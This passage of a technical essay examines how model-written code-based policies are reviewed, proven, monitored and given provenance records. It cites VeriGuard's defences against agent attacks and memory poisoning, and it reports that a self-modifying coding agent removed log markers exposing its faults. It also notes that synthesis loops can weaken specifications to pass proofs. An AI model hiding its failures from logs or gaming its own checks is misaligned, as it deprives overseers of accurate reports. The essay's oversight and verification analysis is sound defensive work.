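where Δt is the duration of a step. In 67 episodes this limit was negative. A single test run can reveal such a failure, while a careful reading of the regression code probably would not.

Numbers are easier to review when each has a name and a simple role. One of the maze controllers has settings called `max_speed`, `goal_position_gain`, `velocity_gain` and `drag_compensation`. It sets a target velocity towards the goal, proportional to the remaining distance up to a maximum speed, and accelerates according to the difference between the target and actual velocities. For any reasonable values of these settings, a reader can predict that the controller will brake after overshooting the goal.

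### Measuring readability

Researchers often treat readability as a property of a policy's form. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers and calls a policy inherently understandable if it is "interpretable by its form", for example because it is a set of rules or an equation. Only three of the 54 works in this group use programs. Taken literally, the definition would also include the cheetah controller, since kernel regression is an equation.

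Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) proposed a behavioural test of interpretability in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*. One language model explains a program in words, and another tries to rebuild the program from the explanation alone. The score measures how similarly the rebuilt program and the original behave. On programs for a real-time strategy game, deliberately obscured versions scored lower than the originals, as expected.

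This is a better test than form, and a controller made of thousands of fitted numbers would probably fail it. But it measures whether a reader can describe what a program does, which is easier than noticing what it fails to do. One model could explain the insurance program perfectly and another could rebuild it from that explanation, but the rebuilt program would still lack the BMI check.

### How many faults people find

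Experiments with known faults measure reviewers more directly. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 developers to review code that failed to check its input properly, the same general kind of fault as the missing BMI check. Many who had missed the vulnerability found it after being warned that there was one, but 60 of the 146 (41%) still could not find it.

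For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application. None of them found all the confirmed vulnerabilities, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more effective. Operators therefore shouldn't assume that one senior engineer's approval is enough.

Reviewers' instructions strongly affect what they find. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, found that asking developers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve detection further. Reviewers of a code-based policy could be asked to find where the code checks each value that comes from a model. Anyone who did this with the insurance program would notice that nothing in the listing checks BMI.

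None of these experiments used code written by a modern model, so it is unclear how well their results apply to such code. Reviewers may be less suspicious of polished code with confident comments, but more suspicious if they know a model wrote it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that existing studies reveal little about how individual reviewers assess AI-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This suggests that AI-generated code takes more work to review, but it doesn't show how many faults the reviewers missed.

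### How much reading still happens

Software teams usually review code through pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can check before they are merged into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that aimed to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached this goal after ten months, and by then about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written.

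The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received more than a bare approval from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. If the number of pull requests doubled over the same period, people gave substantive reviews to about 39 of every 100 before and 42 of every 200 afterwards. In that case, they were probably doing about as much careful reviewing as before, but for twice as many pull requests.

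The company did not undo or repair changes more often than before. This is evidence that less human review need not lead to more trouble, at least over a period of months. But people can only repair faults they notice, and an insurer might never notice that it had approved a drug because of a misread BMI.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in its GitHub dataset received no review, and that other AI agents did most of the reviewing of the rest. When people took part, they were often giving an agent instructions rather than assessing the code themselves. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that scrutiny was weakest for outside contributors, whose AI-assisted changes might seem to need it most. Of 13,618 merged changes from people with no ownership of the project's code, 11,817 (87%) had no human feedback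 from anyone but their author, compared with 61% for core contributors.

The type of contributor may matter more than whether AI wrote the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the analysis by contributor removed the gap. Among "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

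*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits if companies believe they have too few reviewers. In the survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said reviewers understand what the code is meant to do but not every detail, and another 11% said reviewers mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. A reviewer who understood only the intent of the insurance program would know that it extracts data, validates it, makes a decision and logs the result, and would have no reason to suspect a problem.

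Reviewers seem to be focusing more on intent. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Among the 322 who answered questions about how their reviews had changed, 71% agreed that they now concentrate more on higher-level concerns such as design, while 14% disagreed. This focus is suited to catching a wrong objective in a code-based policy, but not a single missing comparison.

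### Models as reviewers

Models can read every line of every version, which few human teams have time to do. They may also find more bugs than people do. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, and it caught more bugs than human contractors who reviewed the same code. The model also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

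In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. This check removes false alarms but doesn't catch faults the model missed. The checking may also explain why Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up with their workload.

A more serious problem arises when the same model writes and reviews the program. In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. Suppose a model's first draft contains 100 faults, and the model can recognise 60 of them when it reads the code. If it reviews its own work during the synthesis loop, it removes those 60. A fresh copy of the same model would then find few of the other 40, while a different model might find 20 of them. A reviewer's success rate on faults planted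 by someone else is therefore a poor guide to how well it will find faults in its own finished programs.

Real models are less consistent than this, so a second look can still help. In Lunghi and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek gained about as much from criticising its own code as from a scanner's alerts. But *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) found that the quality of models' feedback on their own code held them back. Repairs improved much more when a stronger model supplied the feedback. In a small trial with GPT-4, feedback from people also worked better than the model's own. All these models are old now. Newer ones are surely better critics, but the faults they leave behind are also subtler.

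Choosing a model reviewer from another company only partly avoids shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Errors were more correlated between models from the same provider, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers. The study did not test code review, so the exact figure may not apply, but an operator should not multiply two models' miss rates as though their errors were independent.

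What a reviewer finds depends on what it is given to read, as well as on who or what the reviewer is. A model that sees only the insurance program's code cannot know that BMI should be between 10 and 100, whereas one that also sees the specification can check the code against it. But when GPT-6.2 Astra judged records of simulated violations, it missed more of them if it could also read the offending model's reasoning. Code comments may mislead a reviewer in a similar way, so it could be worth having one reviewer read the code without them.

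### The case against reading the code

Some developers have concluded that people should stop reading code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." These developers build automated systems that write, test and release software, and they judge a program by what it does. Guidelines from OWASP, a software security organisation, and the Debian operating system project instead require human review of every change.

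There is a reasonable argument for relying on tests. Reviewers miss many faults even when warned, their attention is limited, and an approval can make people more confident than the review justifies. Developers can easily rerun a test after every revision. For the Walker2d controller, 100 test episodes were far more informative than reading its code.

The argument is weaker for rare cases. If a model misreads BMI badly enough to cause a wrong approval in one chart in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random charts has about a 90% chance of including no such case. A reviewer comparing the specification with the code could find the missing check in a few minutes. Tests can cover it too, but only if someone thinks to include a BMI of 280, and reading the code is one of the best ways to come up with such tests.

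There is also direct evidence that reading code can reveal more faults than testing it. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, Basili and Selby (1987) had programmers look for faults in small programs by reading the code or by testing it in one of two ways. The professionals found more faults by reading. Automated testing has improved greatly since then, so the result may not hold today, but the programs were similar in size to many code-based policies.

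Even CodeRabbit, which releases most of its low-risk changes without human review, sends riskier ones to a person. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payment logic or authorisation rules should go to an engineer who is responsible for that area. Many code-based policies would fall into this category because they make payments or decide what people are entitled to.

The shortage of reviewers is also less of an obstacle for these programs than for software in general. Ordinary software changes every day, while a code-based policy may run unchanged for months and make thousands of decisions a minute, so a few hours of reading can cover millions of decisions. Frequent changes reduce this advantage. Trooskens and colleagues want to regenerate parts of a program whenever its accuracy in service declines. An operator who did this every week would need a weekly review,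 or would soon be running code that nobody had read.

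## What can be proved before the program runs and what only a monitor can enforce

An operator who regenerates a program every week may not have anyone free to read each version, but a computer can recheck a proof each time. A proof here is a mathematical argument that the program has some property on every input, including inputs no tester would think of. For example, someone might try to prove that the insurance program never approves a patient without diabetes whose recorded BMI is outside the range 30 to 100. The attempt would fail on the printed code, because a BMI of 280 is a counterexample. If the missing range check were added, the proof would succeed and cover every possible chart.

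Proof has limits, and so does the alternative of watching the program and stopping it when it is about to break a rule.

### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, concerns what programs do when they run. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, no checker can determine for every program whether it will ever pay more than $10,000. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word `eval`, which a checker can always determine.

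Suppose a perfect checker for the payment question existed. Take any program A that makes no payments, and write a new program that first runs A and then pays $20,000. The new program breaks the limit if A finishes, and otherwise never reaches the payment. The checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

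The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about every program. Designers can still prove things about a particular program, and most code-based policies are much simpler than the programs the theorem depends on. Designers can also restrict the language. If it has no unlimited loops or recursion, every program finishes, and if a program has only finitely many states, a computer can in principle explore them all. They can also use a checker that rejects any program it cannot decide. For example, a checker that must ensure programs finish could accept only those that finish within 100 steps, but it would then reject good programs that take longer.

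Meyer's *Soundness and completeness* calls a checker sound if it rejects every program that violates the property being checked, and complete if it accepts every program that satisfies it. A checker can trivially be sound by rejecting all programs, or complete by accepting them all. For most interesting properties of behaviour, Rice's theorem means that no checker can be both.

Whether a tool is unsound or incomplete depends on what counts as a violation. Suppose a tool wrongly reports that some code can never run. If the tool only warns programmers about useless code, the report is a false alarm and the tool is incomplete. But if a compiler uses the same report to delete the code, the tool is unsound.

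A sound checker has a recall of 100%, so none of the security scanners with measured recall in the earlier comparison is sound. Meyer considers missed violations worse than false alarms, but he also warns that "false alarms kill an analyzer", because programmers stop reading the reports. False alarms matter less when a model writes the code, since the model can rewrite a safe program until the checker accepts it. Soundness also removes a problem with returning error messages to the synthesizer, which is that a revision can stop a scanner's warning without fixing the flaw. A sound checker will keep rejecting the program while the flaw remains.

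Real tools are often sound only for part of a language. Meyer notes that tools may not yet handle features such as exceptions and reflection (where a program inspects or changes itself while running). An operator who relies on a proof should therefore forbid the synthesizer to use any feature the prover does not handle.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

A monitor can block a $20,000 payment when the program requests it, without having to predict anything about the program as a whole. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules can be enforced by a monitor that observes a program's steps and halts it when the next step would break a rule. He uses "security policies" to mean rules about acceptable behaviour.

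Let σ be a run, written as a sequence of steps, and let σ[..i] be its first i steps. The monitor applies some test P̂ to the run so far. Schneider derives three requirements:

1. The program obeys the rule exactly when P̂(σ) is true for every run σ, so the rule judges each run by itself.
2. If P̂ is false for a partial run, it is false for every continuation. The monitor cannot let a bad step pass in the hope that a later one will make up for it, because the program may stop first.
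3. If P̂(σ) is false, then P̂(σ[..i]) is already false for some finite i, so the monitor can detect the violation at a definite point.

Rules that meet these requirements are safety properties, which state that some identifiable bad thing never happens. "Never pay more than $10,000" is one, because the payment request shows the amount. "Never pay the same invoice twice" is another, which a monitor can enforce by storing the number of each paid invoice and refusing any request that repeats one. An operator can run several monitors together, and the program then has to satisfy all their rules.

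"Every claim is eventually answered" is a liveness property, meaning that something good must eventually happen. The program could always answer a waiting claim later, so no finite record proves a violation. Schneider gives the example of a seller whose customer has paid for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot make the seller provide it, because the seller may stop altogether. Halting a program that has left a claim unanswered does not help the claimant either.

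Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it. If no claim may wait longer than 30 days, stopping the program will not keep a waiting claim from passing the deadline. Schneider's solution is to count the program's steps instead of days. If a claim is still waiting after the program has taken 1,000 actions since it arrived, the monitor can block the next action. This prevents the program from putting other work ahead of the claim indefinitely, but it does not ensure that the claim is answered.

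A third kind of rule compares several runs. For example, a rule might require that an insurer's decision not depend on the applicant's sex, so that π(x, a) = π(x, b) for any sexes a and b and any other data x. If the program denies a woman's claim, that run does not show a monitor whether the program would have approved the same claim from a man. Schneider places rules about information flow in this group, and no monitor that judges runs one at a time can enforce such a rule exactly.

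### When the program has to be rewritten

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with static analysis and rewriting, which are both applied before the program runs. Static analysis accepts or rejects the program in finite time, while rewriting changes it so that it cannot break the rule.

In their model, a monitor can enforce nearly every rule that static analysis can, because it can read the program as soon as it loads and run the same analysis. It can also enforce a payment limit when no analysis can determine whether the program will exceed it. But static analysis has practical advantages. It doesn't slow the program down, and it finds a fault before the program has done anything. A monitor may interrupt a transfer after the money has left one account but before it reaches the other, and someone then has to reverse the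 withdrawal.

A rewriter R turns a program M into a program R(M). Hamlen and colleagues require that R(M) always obeys the rule, and that if M already obeyed it, R(M) behaves equivalently to M. Their example is a file whose existence must stay secret from untrusted programs. The rewriter changes each request for a directory listing so that the listing omits the file. It doesn't have to determine whether a program would have reacted to the file, because the change prevents any such reaction and leaves programs that would have ignored the file behaving as before.

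The same method suits the insurer's rule. The operator can rewrite the program so that it always receives the same placeholder in place of the applicant's sex. If the program never used that information, its decisions stay the same. For a pure program that always finishes quickly, the operator can also add a wrapper that runs the program once for each possible value and refers the case to a person if the decisions differ. The wrapped program then treats applicants alike if their data differ only in sex.

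Hamlen and colleagues also corrected the earlier theory, which had counted as enforceable some rules that no monitor can enforce. A monitor's own actions can break a rule. If a monitor can only stop programs, it cannot enforce the rule that every program must write a log entry before stopping, because stopping a program that has not yet written one would break the rule. A monitor can also detect a violation too late. Suppose a program declares that it has finished with a shared resource, and the system then gives the resource to another program. If the first program uses the resource again, only then can the monitor detect that the declaration was false.

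| Rule | Proof before release | Monitor | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never pay more than $10,000 (safety) | Works for many programs, but a sound checker may refuse some safe ones | Fits best: refuses the payment | Works by inserting the monitor's check into the code |
| Every claim is eventually answered (liveness) | Fits best, if the program keeps running | Cannot enforce it; can limit how many other actions come first | Works only with a cut-off, which also affects slow but correct programs |
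| The decision does not depend on sex (several runs compared) | Works if the code clearly never uses the information | Cannot enforce it from single runs | Fits best: removes the information from the input |

Proofs of liveness usually rely on a quantity that keeps falling. If a program always handles the oldest claim first, the number of claims ahead of any given claim falls by one each time the program finishes a claim. That number cannot fall below zero, so the program must eventually reach the given claim. The proof depends on the program finishing each claim and on nobody switching it off.

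### A proof for a four-line program

This function calculates how much to pay on an invoice under a daily limit. All amounts are in whole cents, and `paid` is the total already paid that day.

```
def payment(amount, paid, limit):
    if amount <= 0 or amount > limit - paid:
        return 0
    return amount
```

The specification consists of a precondition, which must be true before the function runs, and a postcondition, which must be true afterwards. Here the precondition is 0 ≤ paid ≤ limit. The postcondition is r ≥ 0 and paid + r ≤ limit, where r is the returned amount. Logicians write such a specification as {precondition} program {postcondition} and call it a Hoare triple.

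The function can return in two places. If it returns 0, then r = 0 satisfies the first part of the postcondition, and paid + 0 ≤ limit follows from the precondition. If it reaches the last line, both conditions in the `if` were false, so amount > 0 and amount ≤ limit − paid. Adding `paid` to both sides of the second inequality gives paid + amount ≤ limit. The postcondition therefore holds in both cases.

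The result extends to the whole day, so the total never exceeds the limit, however many invoices arrive and in whatever order. The total starts at 0, and after each call the calling program adds r to it. By the postcondition, the new total is still between 0 and the limit, so the precondition holds for the next call.

An automated prover makes the same argument by turning each path through the code into a logical formula and searching for values that make the formula false. If the synthesizer had written `amount > limit` without subtracting `paid` from the limit, the search would find a counterexample, such as a limit of $10,000 with $9,000 already paid and an invoice for $5,000. A tester could find this case too, but only by trying an invoice that is below the full limit and above the amount remaining.

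The proof relies on assumptions that are easy to overlook. It assumes that amounts are whole numbers. In Python, decimal amounts can include a special value called "not a number", for which both comparisons in the `if` are false, so the function would return that value as the payment. The proof also assumes that only one copy of the program runs at a time. If two copies both read a total of $0 before either updates it, each can pay out the full limit. The specification also does not cover duplicate payments, so a program that pays the same $400 invoice ten times satisfies it.

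### Verified controllers for a racing car

Proofs about agents' policies became practical when researchers stopped representing policies as large neural networks. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive in a racing simulator and then searched for a short program that imitated it. They wrote a template that limited the search to a few standard controllers with conditions for switching between them.

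The resulting program for acceleration uses two of the 29 available sensors. Its target engine-speed reading is 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. The acceleration depends on the current gap between the reading and the target, the sum of recent gaps and the latest change in engine speed.

Verma and colleagues proved that this program responds smoothly. If the changes between the last six engine-speed readings add up to less than 0.006, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. This limit follows from the program's constants. The program multiplies the latest change in engine speed by 48.79, which adds at most about 0.29. It multiplies the gap from the target by 3.97, which adds about 0.02 through the readings and another 0.16 if the target switches between 0.44 and 0.40. The remaining terms are tiny, so the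 total is at most about 0.48.

They also proved that the acceleration command stays between −54.53 and 53.03, provided that engine speed reads between 0 and 1 and track position between −1 and 1. They acknowledge that this bound is of little use here, because the simulator limits commands to its own permitted range. They could not prove comparable properties of the neural network in reasonable time. It had three layers of 600 nodes, while a leading prover at the time had been tested on networks at most 300 nodes wide.

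The program was slower than the network, at about 62 seconds a lap against 54 on one track and 159 against 110 on a harder one. But it completed all four tracks that neither had trained on, while the network crashed on all four. The two proofs don't explain that success, because they describe only how the controller turns sensor readings into commands. A proof that the car stays on the track would also need equations for how the car moves, and would be only as accurate as those equations.

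Other researchers extract decision trees from trained networks for the same reason. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the speed is above 30, and each route through the tests ends in an action. To prove that an agent never accelerates near an obstacle, a prover can check that the results along every route ending in "accelerate" rule out a nearby obstacle. This is quick for a small tree. The proof covers only the tree, so the operator has to run the tree instead of the network it came from.

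### VeriGuard

A language model can write the specification itself. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that turns a request such as "the agent cannot send emails outside the company" into a Python function that allows or denies each action. The agent is run by a model, but the function is an ordinary program, and the same kind of function could check the actions of a code-based policy.

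A model first writes the guard function and a list of constraints, which become preconditions and postconditions. The system looks for ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them, or chooses the most plausible answers if no user is available. It then generates tests and has the model correct the function until it passes them. Finally, Nagini, a prover for Python, checks whether the function satisfies its constraints. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

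When the agent proposes an action, a model reads the agent's inputs and outputs and extracts the values that the guard needs, such as the list of recipients. The proof covers what the guard does with those values, but not whether the model extracted them correctly. A code-based policy can avoid this extraction step by passing the recipient or the amount directly to the guard.

On a benchmark of four types of attack on agents, the average success rate against undefended Gemini-2.5-Flash was 51.9%, and VeriGuard reduced it to zero. The proof probably contributed little to this reduction. When Miculicich and colleagues added the components one at a time, the rate fell to about 10% with the first version of the guard and reached zero before they added the prover. A simpler defence, in which a language model judged each action directly, also reduced the rate to zero.

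VeriGuard's measured advantage over that simpler defence, the model as judge, was that agents completed more of their legitimate tasks, 63.3% compared with 40.2%. When VeriGuard only blocked the offending tool, agents completed 44.6%, so most of the advantage seems to come from telling the agent which rule it had broken and letting it make a new plan.

Proven guards still made mistakes. On a benchmark of rules about what particular users may do on websites, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99% of forbidden actions, but about 9% of the actions it blocked were permitted. Its accuracy was 95.1%. AGrail, which uses a model to do the checking and stores earlier checks, reached 98.4% with GPT-4o, according to AGrail's developers. VeriGuard got every case right on a second benchmark, about access to hospital databases, where the rules are closer to a simple table of permissions.

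### Translating written rules into Cedar

Organisations often have their rules in documents already. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, presented in 2026, describes a pipeline that translates such documents, along with an agent's instructions and the descriptions of its tools, into Cedar, a language for stating who may do what to which resource. One model writes the formal rules and another criticises them. A payment limit in Cedar might look like this:

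```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { resource.amount > 10000 };
```

Restricting a language can make proof easier, as in Cedar, which has no loops. A prover can check properties of a whole set of rules, such as whether any request could get past a given limit or whether a new version permits anything that the old one forbade. But Cedar evaluates each request separately, so a rule can enforce a daily limit only if the calling program supplies the day's total.

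On MedAgentBench, a benchmark of medical tasks, the pipeline's translated rules reportedly covered substantially more of the written specification than hand-coded rules from earlier work. Coverage matters because a rule that nobody has translated cannot be enforced automatically. However, a Cedar rule can cover a sentence in a hospital's document and still misstate it, and a prover that reads only Cedar would not detect the error.

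### The objection that the specification may be wrong

Even a correct proof shows only that a program matches its specification, while an operator wants to know whether the program will do the right thing. Critics of formal proof can therefore doubt its value without disputing any proof. A program can match its specification and still do the wrong thing because the specification leaves something out, as with the duplicate invoices, or misdescribes the world, as it would if two copies of the payment program ran at once.

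Even a simple rule can be hard to define precisely. Schneider discusses a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The formal version works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of getting a message out, and some of these may be hard to find. The insurer's rule has a similar weakness. A program that never receives an applicant's sex satisfies π(x, a) = π(x, b), because the formula holds all other data fixed, but it can still treat men and women differently if it uses their occupation or medical history.

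The objection is stronger when one model writes both the program and the specification. If the model treats a daily limit as a limit on each invoice, it may write both the code and the postcondition that way, and the proof will succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that their model can get the constraints wrong and that the guarantee depends on a person checking them. Their procedure also gives the model the previous version of the guard when it rewrites the constraints, so a mistake in the guard's code may influence the constraints that the code has to meet.

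The synthesis loop may also weaken the specification. In VeriGuard, a failed proof can lead the loop to change the guard or its constraints. Changing the constraints is sometimes right, but it is also the easiest way to make a proof succeed. Any program satisfies a postcondition that is always true, and it satisfies every postcondition if its preconditions contradict each other, because no input then meets them. The danger is the same as in selection on a flawed score, except that here the loop can edit the specification, which serves as the score.

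One reply is that people can check a specification more easily than a program. This is most true of long or numerical programs with a few simple things they must never do. The cheetah controller built from thousands of recorded steps is almost impossible to read, for example, while a limit on its joint torques takes one line. It is hardly true of the four-line payment function, whose specification is about as long as the code. The reply also doesn't help much when the specification has to describe everything the program should do, as the coverage rule for a drug does.

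A second reply is to make the specification independent of the program. A person, or at least a different model, can write it before synthesis starts, and the pipeline can prevent the synthesizer from changing it. Using a different model helps only partly, because Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes. VeriGuard's results offer some evidence that questioning the specification is worthwhile. Attacks that plant false information in an agent's memory succeeded 15% of the time with its step for finding and resolving ambiguities, compared with 31.75% without it. Miculicich and colleagues did not run the more direct test of measuring how often the final constraints matched what the user meant.

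Operators can also test a specification. Schneider recommends deriving consequences from it, trying it on particular scenarios or building a prototype, and watching for results that conflict with the informal requirement. Operators can also put a deliberate fault into the program and see whether the proof fails. If they change the payment function's caller to pay every invoice twice and the function still passes, the specification needs a rule about duplicates. They can also easily check that at least one realistic input satisfies the preconditions.

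Tests and reviews also need a standard of correct behaviour, and that standard can be just as wrong as the specification used in a proof. This is a fair answer to anyone who would abandon proof in favour of testing, but it gives an operator little reason to drop the other checks once a program is "verified". A test against past invoices that people handled correctly might reveal that the specification lacks a rule about duplicates, which a proof from that specification never would.

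Assumptions about the world are easier to handle than missing rules, because a monitor can check many of them while the program runs. Before each payment, it can confirm that the amount is a whole number of cents, that `paid` matches the bank's record and that no other copy of the program is making a payment. If any of these is false, the proof no longer applies and the monitor can refuse the payment. The monitor will still let the program pay the same invoice ten times if nobody has written a rule against that.

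## Recording where the program came from

Suppose that a year after release, an auditor finds that the insurance program approved a drug for a patient with a recorded BMI of 280. The auditor can see from the code that the immediate cause was a missing range check. But the code doesn't show whether the insurer is running the version its reviewers approved, whether the model that wrote the program was ever given the requirement for a range check, or whether a revision removed the check from an earlier version.

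A provenance record should let an outsider confirm that the running program is the one that was reviewed, and find out which model wrote it and from what instructions, which candidates failed and why, and who approved the result. It should also state the objective and the feedback, since both shape the program. Ordinary development tools record little of this. TODO Group (2026), a network of offices that manage open-source software inside organisations, points out that the version-control system Git records who committed a change, and automated testing records which checks passed. These records may not explain how a model produced the code or how closely anyone supervised it.

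### An example record

The table shows a possible record for the insurance program. The model, its temperature, the specification in YAML (a structured text format) and the four checks match the system that Trooskens and colleagues describe. The other details are hypothetical. "Word" marks anything an outsider must take on the recorder's word.

| Field | Example entry | What an outsider can rely on |
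|---|---|---|
| Artifact | SHA-256 hash of the release package | Proved: anyone with the package can recompute the hash |
| Dependencies and settings | Names, versions and hashes of 14 libraries, the Python version and the configuration file | Proved for each listed file; word that the list is complete |
| Specification | Hash of the YAML file, version 7 | Proved that this is the file the signer named; word that the model received it |
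| Synthesizer | claude-opus-4-5-20251101, temperature 0 | Word, unless the model's provider signs too |
| Instructions | Hashes of the prompt, the code templates and the text on health-data rules | Proved that these are the files the signer named; word that the model received them |
| Objective and selection rule | Release the first version that passes the security, syntax, execution and accuracy checks | Word |
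| Feedback | Stored error messages from each failed check | Word |
| Candidates | Version 1 failed the type check; version 2 wrongly denied 4 of 200 known cases; version 3 passed | Results checkable by rerunning the stored versions; word that there were no others |
| Withheld test | 100 further charts, all decided correctly | Result checkable by rerunning; word that the model never received the charts |
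| Model called in service | Name, prompt and output format of the model that reads the charts | Proved that the program requests this model; provider's word that it supplies it |
| Approval | A clinician and an engineer each signed the artifact's hash | Proved that both keys signed; word that both people read the code |
| Time | 3 November 2026, countersigned by an outside timestamping service | Proved, if the service is honest, that the record existed by then |

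The signature covers every row, but Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) warn in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, a proposed standard for logs of agents' work, that a valid signature establishes who produced a record and not whether its contents are accurate. It also can't reveal changes made before signing. They add that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. For example, the self-modifying coding agent in *Darwin Godel Machine* removed the log markers that exposed its faults. A separate component should therefore write the record and hold the signing key.

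The list of candidates is the hardest entry to verify. If the search tried 300 versions and the operator recorded only three, the hashes of those three will still match. This matters because a longer search is more likely to select a program that exploits a flaw in its tests. The model provider's bill is a rough independent check, since 300 attempts cost far more than three. The operator can also register each run with an outside party before it starts, so that an abandoned run is still on record and someone can ask about it.

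### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256 produces a 256-bit number, and changing one comma in the program gives a completely different result. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes are very strong evidence that the files are identical.

To sign a record m, the signer uses a private key k to compute a signature s = Sign(k, m). Anyone with the matching public key K can run Verify(K, m, s), which succeeds only if the holder of k signed exactly m. If somebody later changes "4 of 200" to "0 of 200" in the record, verification fails.

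In-toto, an open framework for recording how people make software, gives such signed statements a common format called an attestation. Each attestation has a subject (the artifact's name and hash) and a predicate (a claim about the artifact). The insurance program might have one attestation from the service that packaged it, one from the test system and one from each reviewer. Because they all contain the program's hash, nobody can attach an approval to a different program.

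Before starting the program, the host computes the package's hash and runs the program only if the required people and systems have signed that hash. The operator can repeat this check on machines already in service, much as inspectors do with gambling software. The hash has to cover everything that affects a decision. If the BMI threshold is in a settings file outside the package, someone can change it from 30 to 20 without affecting the hash.

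For controllers made of fitted numbers, such as Zhang and colleagues' two Hopper controllers, the record should also include the scripts used to select the data.

### SLSA and code written by models

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is an industry specification for judging how far to trust a provenance record. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025) and still current in June 2026, has two tracks, one for building software and one for managing its source code.

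SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero. At level 1 a record exists, and it helps people catch mistakes but is trivial to forge. At level 2 a hosted build platform generates and signs the record, so forging it takes a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one. At level 3 the platform also prevents runs from influencing one another and keeps the signing secrets away from the build steps. Keeping them away is especially important when one of the steps is a coding agent, because an agent that can reach the secrets can sign any claim about itself.

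Version 1.2 of SLSA added the source track. According to the *Source* requirements, level 1 means that the organisation uses version control, and level 2 means that it preserves the history and issues a record for each revision. Level 3 adds rules that the system enforces automatically, and level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change.

These requirements do not fit model-written code well. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, and a trusted robot as authorised automation whose identity and code nobody can influence alone. A hosted model seems to be neither, because its provider can change it without anyone else's approval. Level 4 accepts a change if the uploader and the reviewer are different trusted persons. An engineer who uploads a model's program without reading it therefore counts as one of the two, and only one other person has to review it. If the model uploads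 the program under its own identity, two people have to review it. Operators of code-based policies should require either the second arrangement or a signed statement from the uploader that they have read the code.

An organisation may also permanently exempt a trusted robot from two-party review, such as a bot that imports code from elsewhere or Dependabot, which proposes updates to dependencies. Giving a synthesizer the same exemption would remove human review from the code that needs it.

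The source track also starts too late to cover a synthesis loop. A search through dozens of versions would normally take place on an unprotected branch or in another system, and the source control system may provide no information about revisions from there. An operator can add its own properties to each revision's summary, such as one stating that a full synthesis record exists. The operator also defines these properties, so an outsider would need its documentation to interpret them.

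Provenance shows where a program came from, not whether it is safe. SLSA explicitly excludes from its scope code quality and organisations that produce malicious software on purpose. The insurance program could meet the highest level of both SLSA tracks and still approve a patient with a BMI of 280.

### Bills of materials and NIST guidance

A software bill of materials lists a program's components. When someone discovers a flaw in a library, the operator can search these lists to find every affected program. SLSA's introduction compares the list to the ingredients on a food label, and SLSA to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the label credible.

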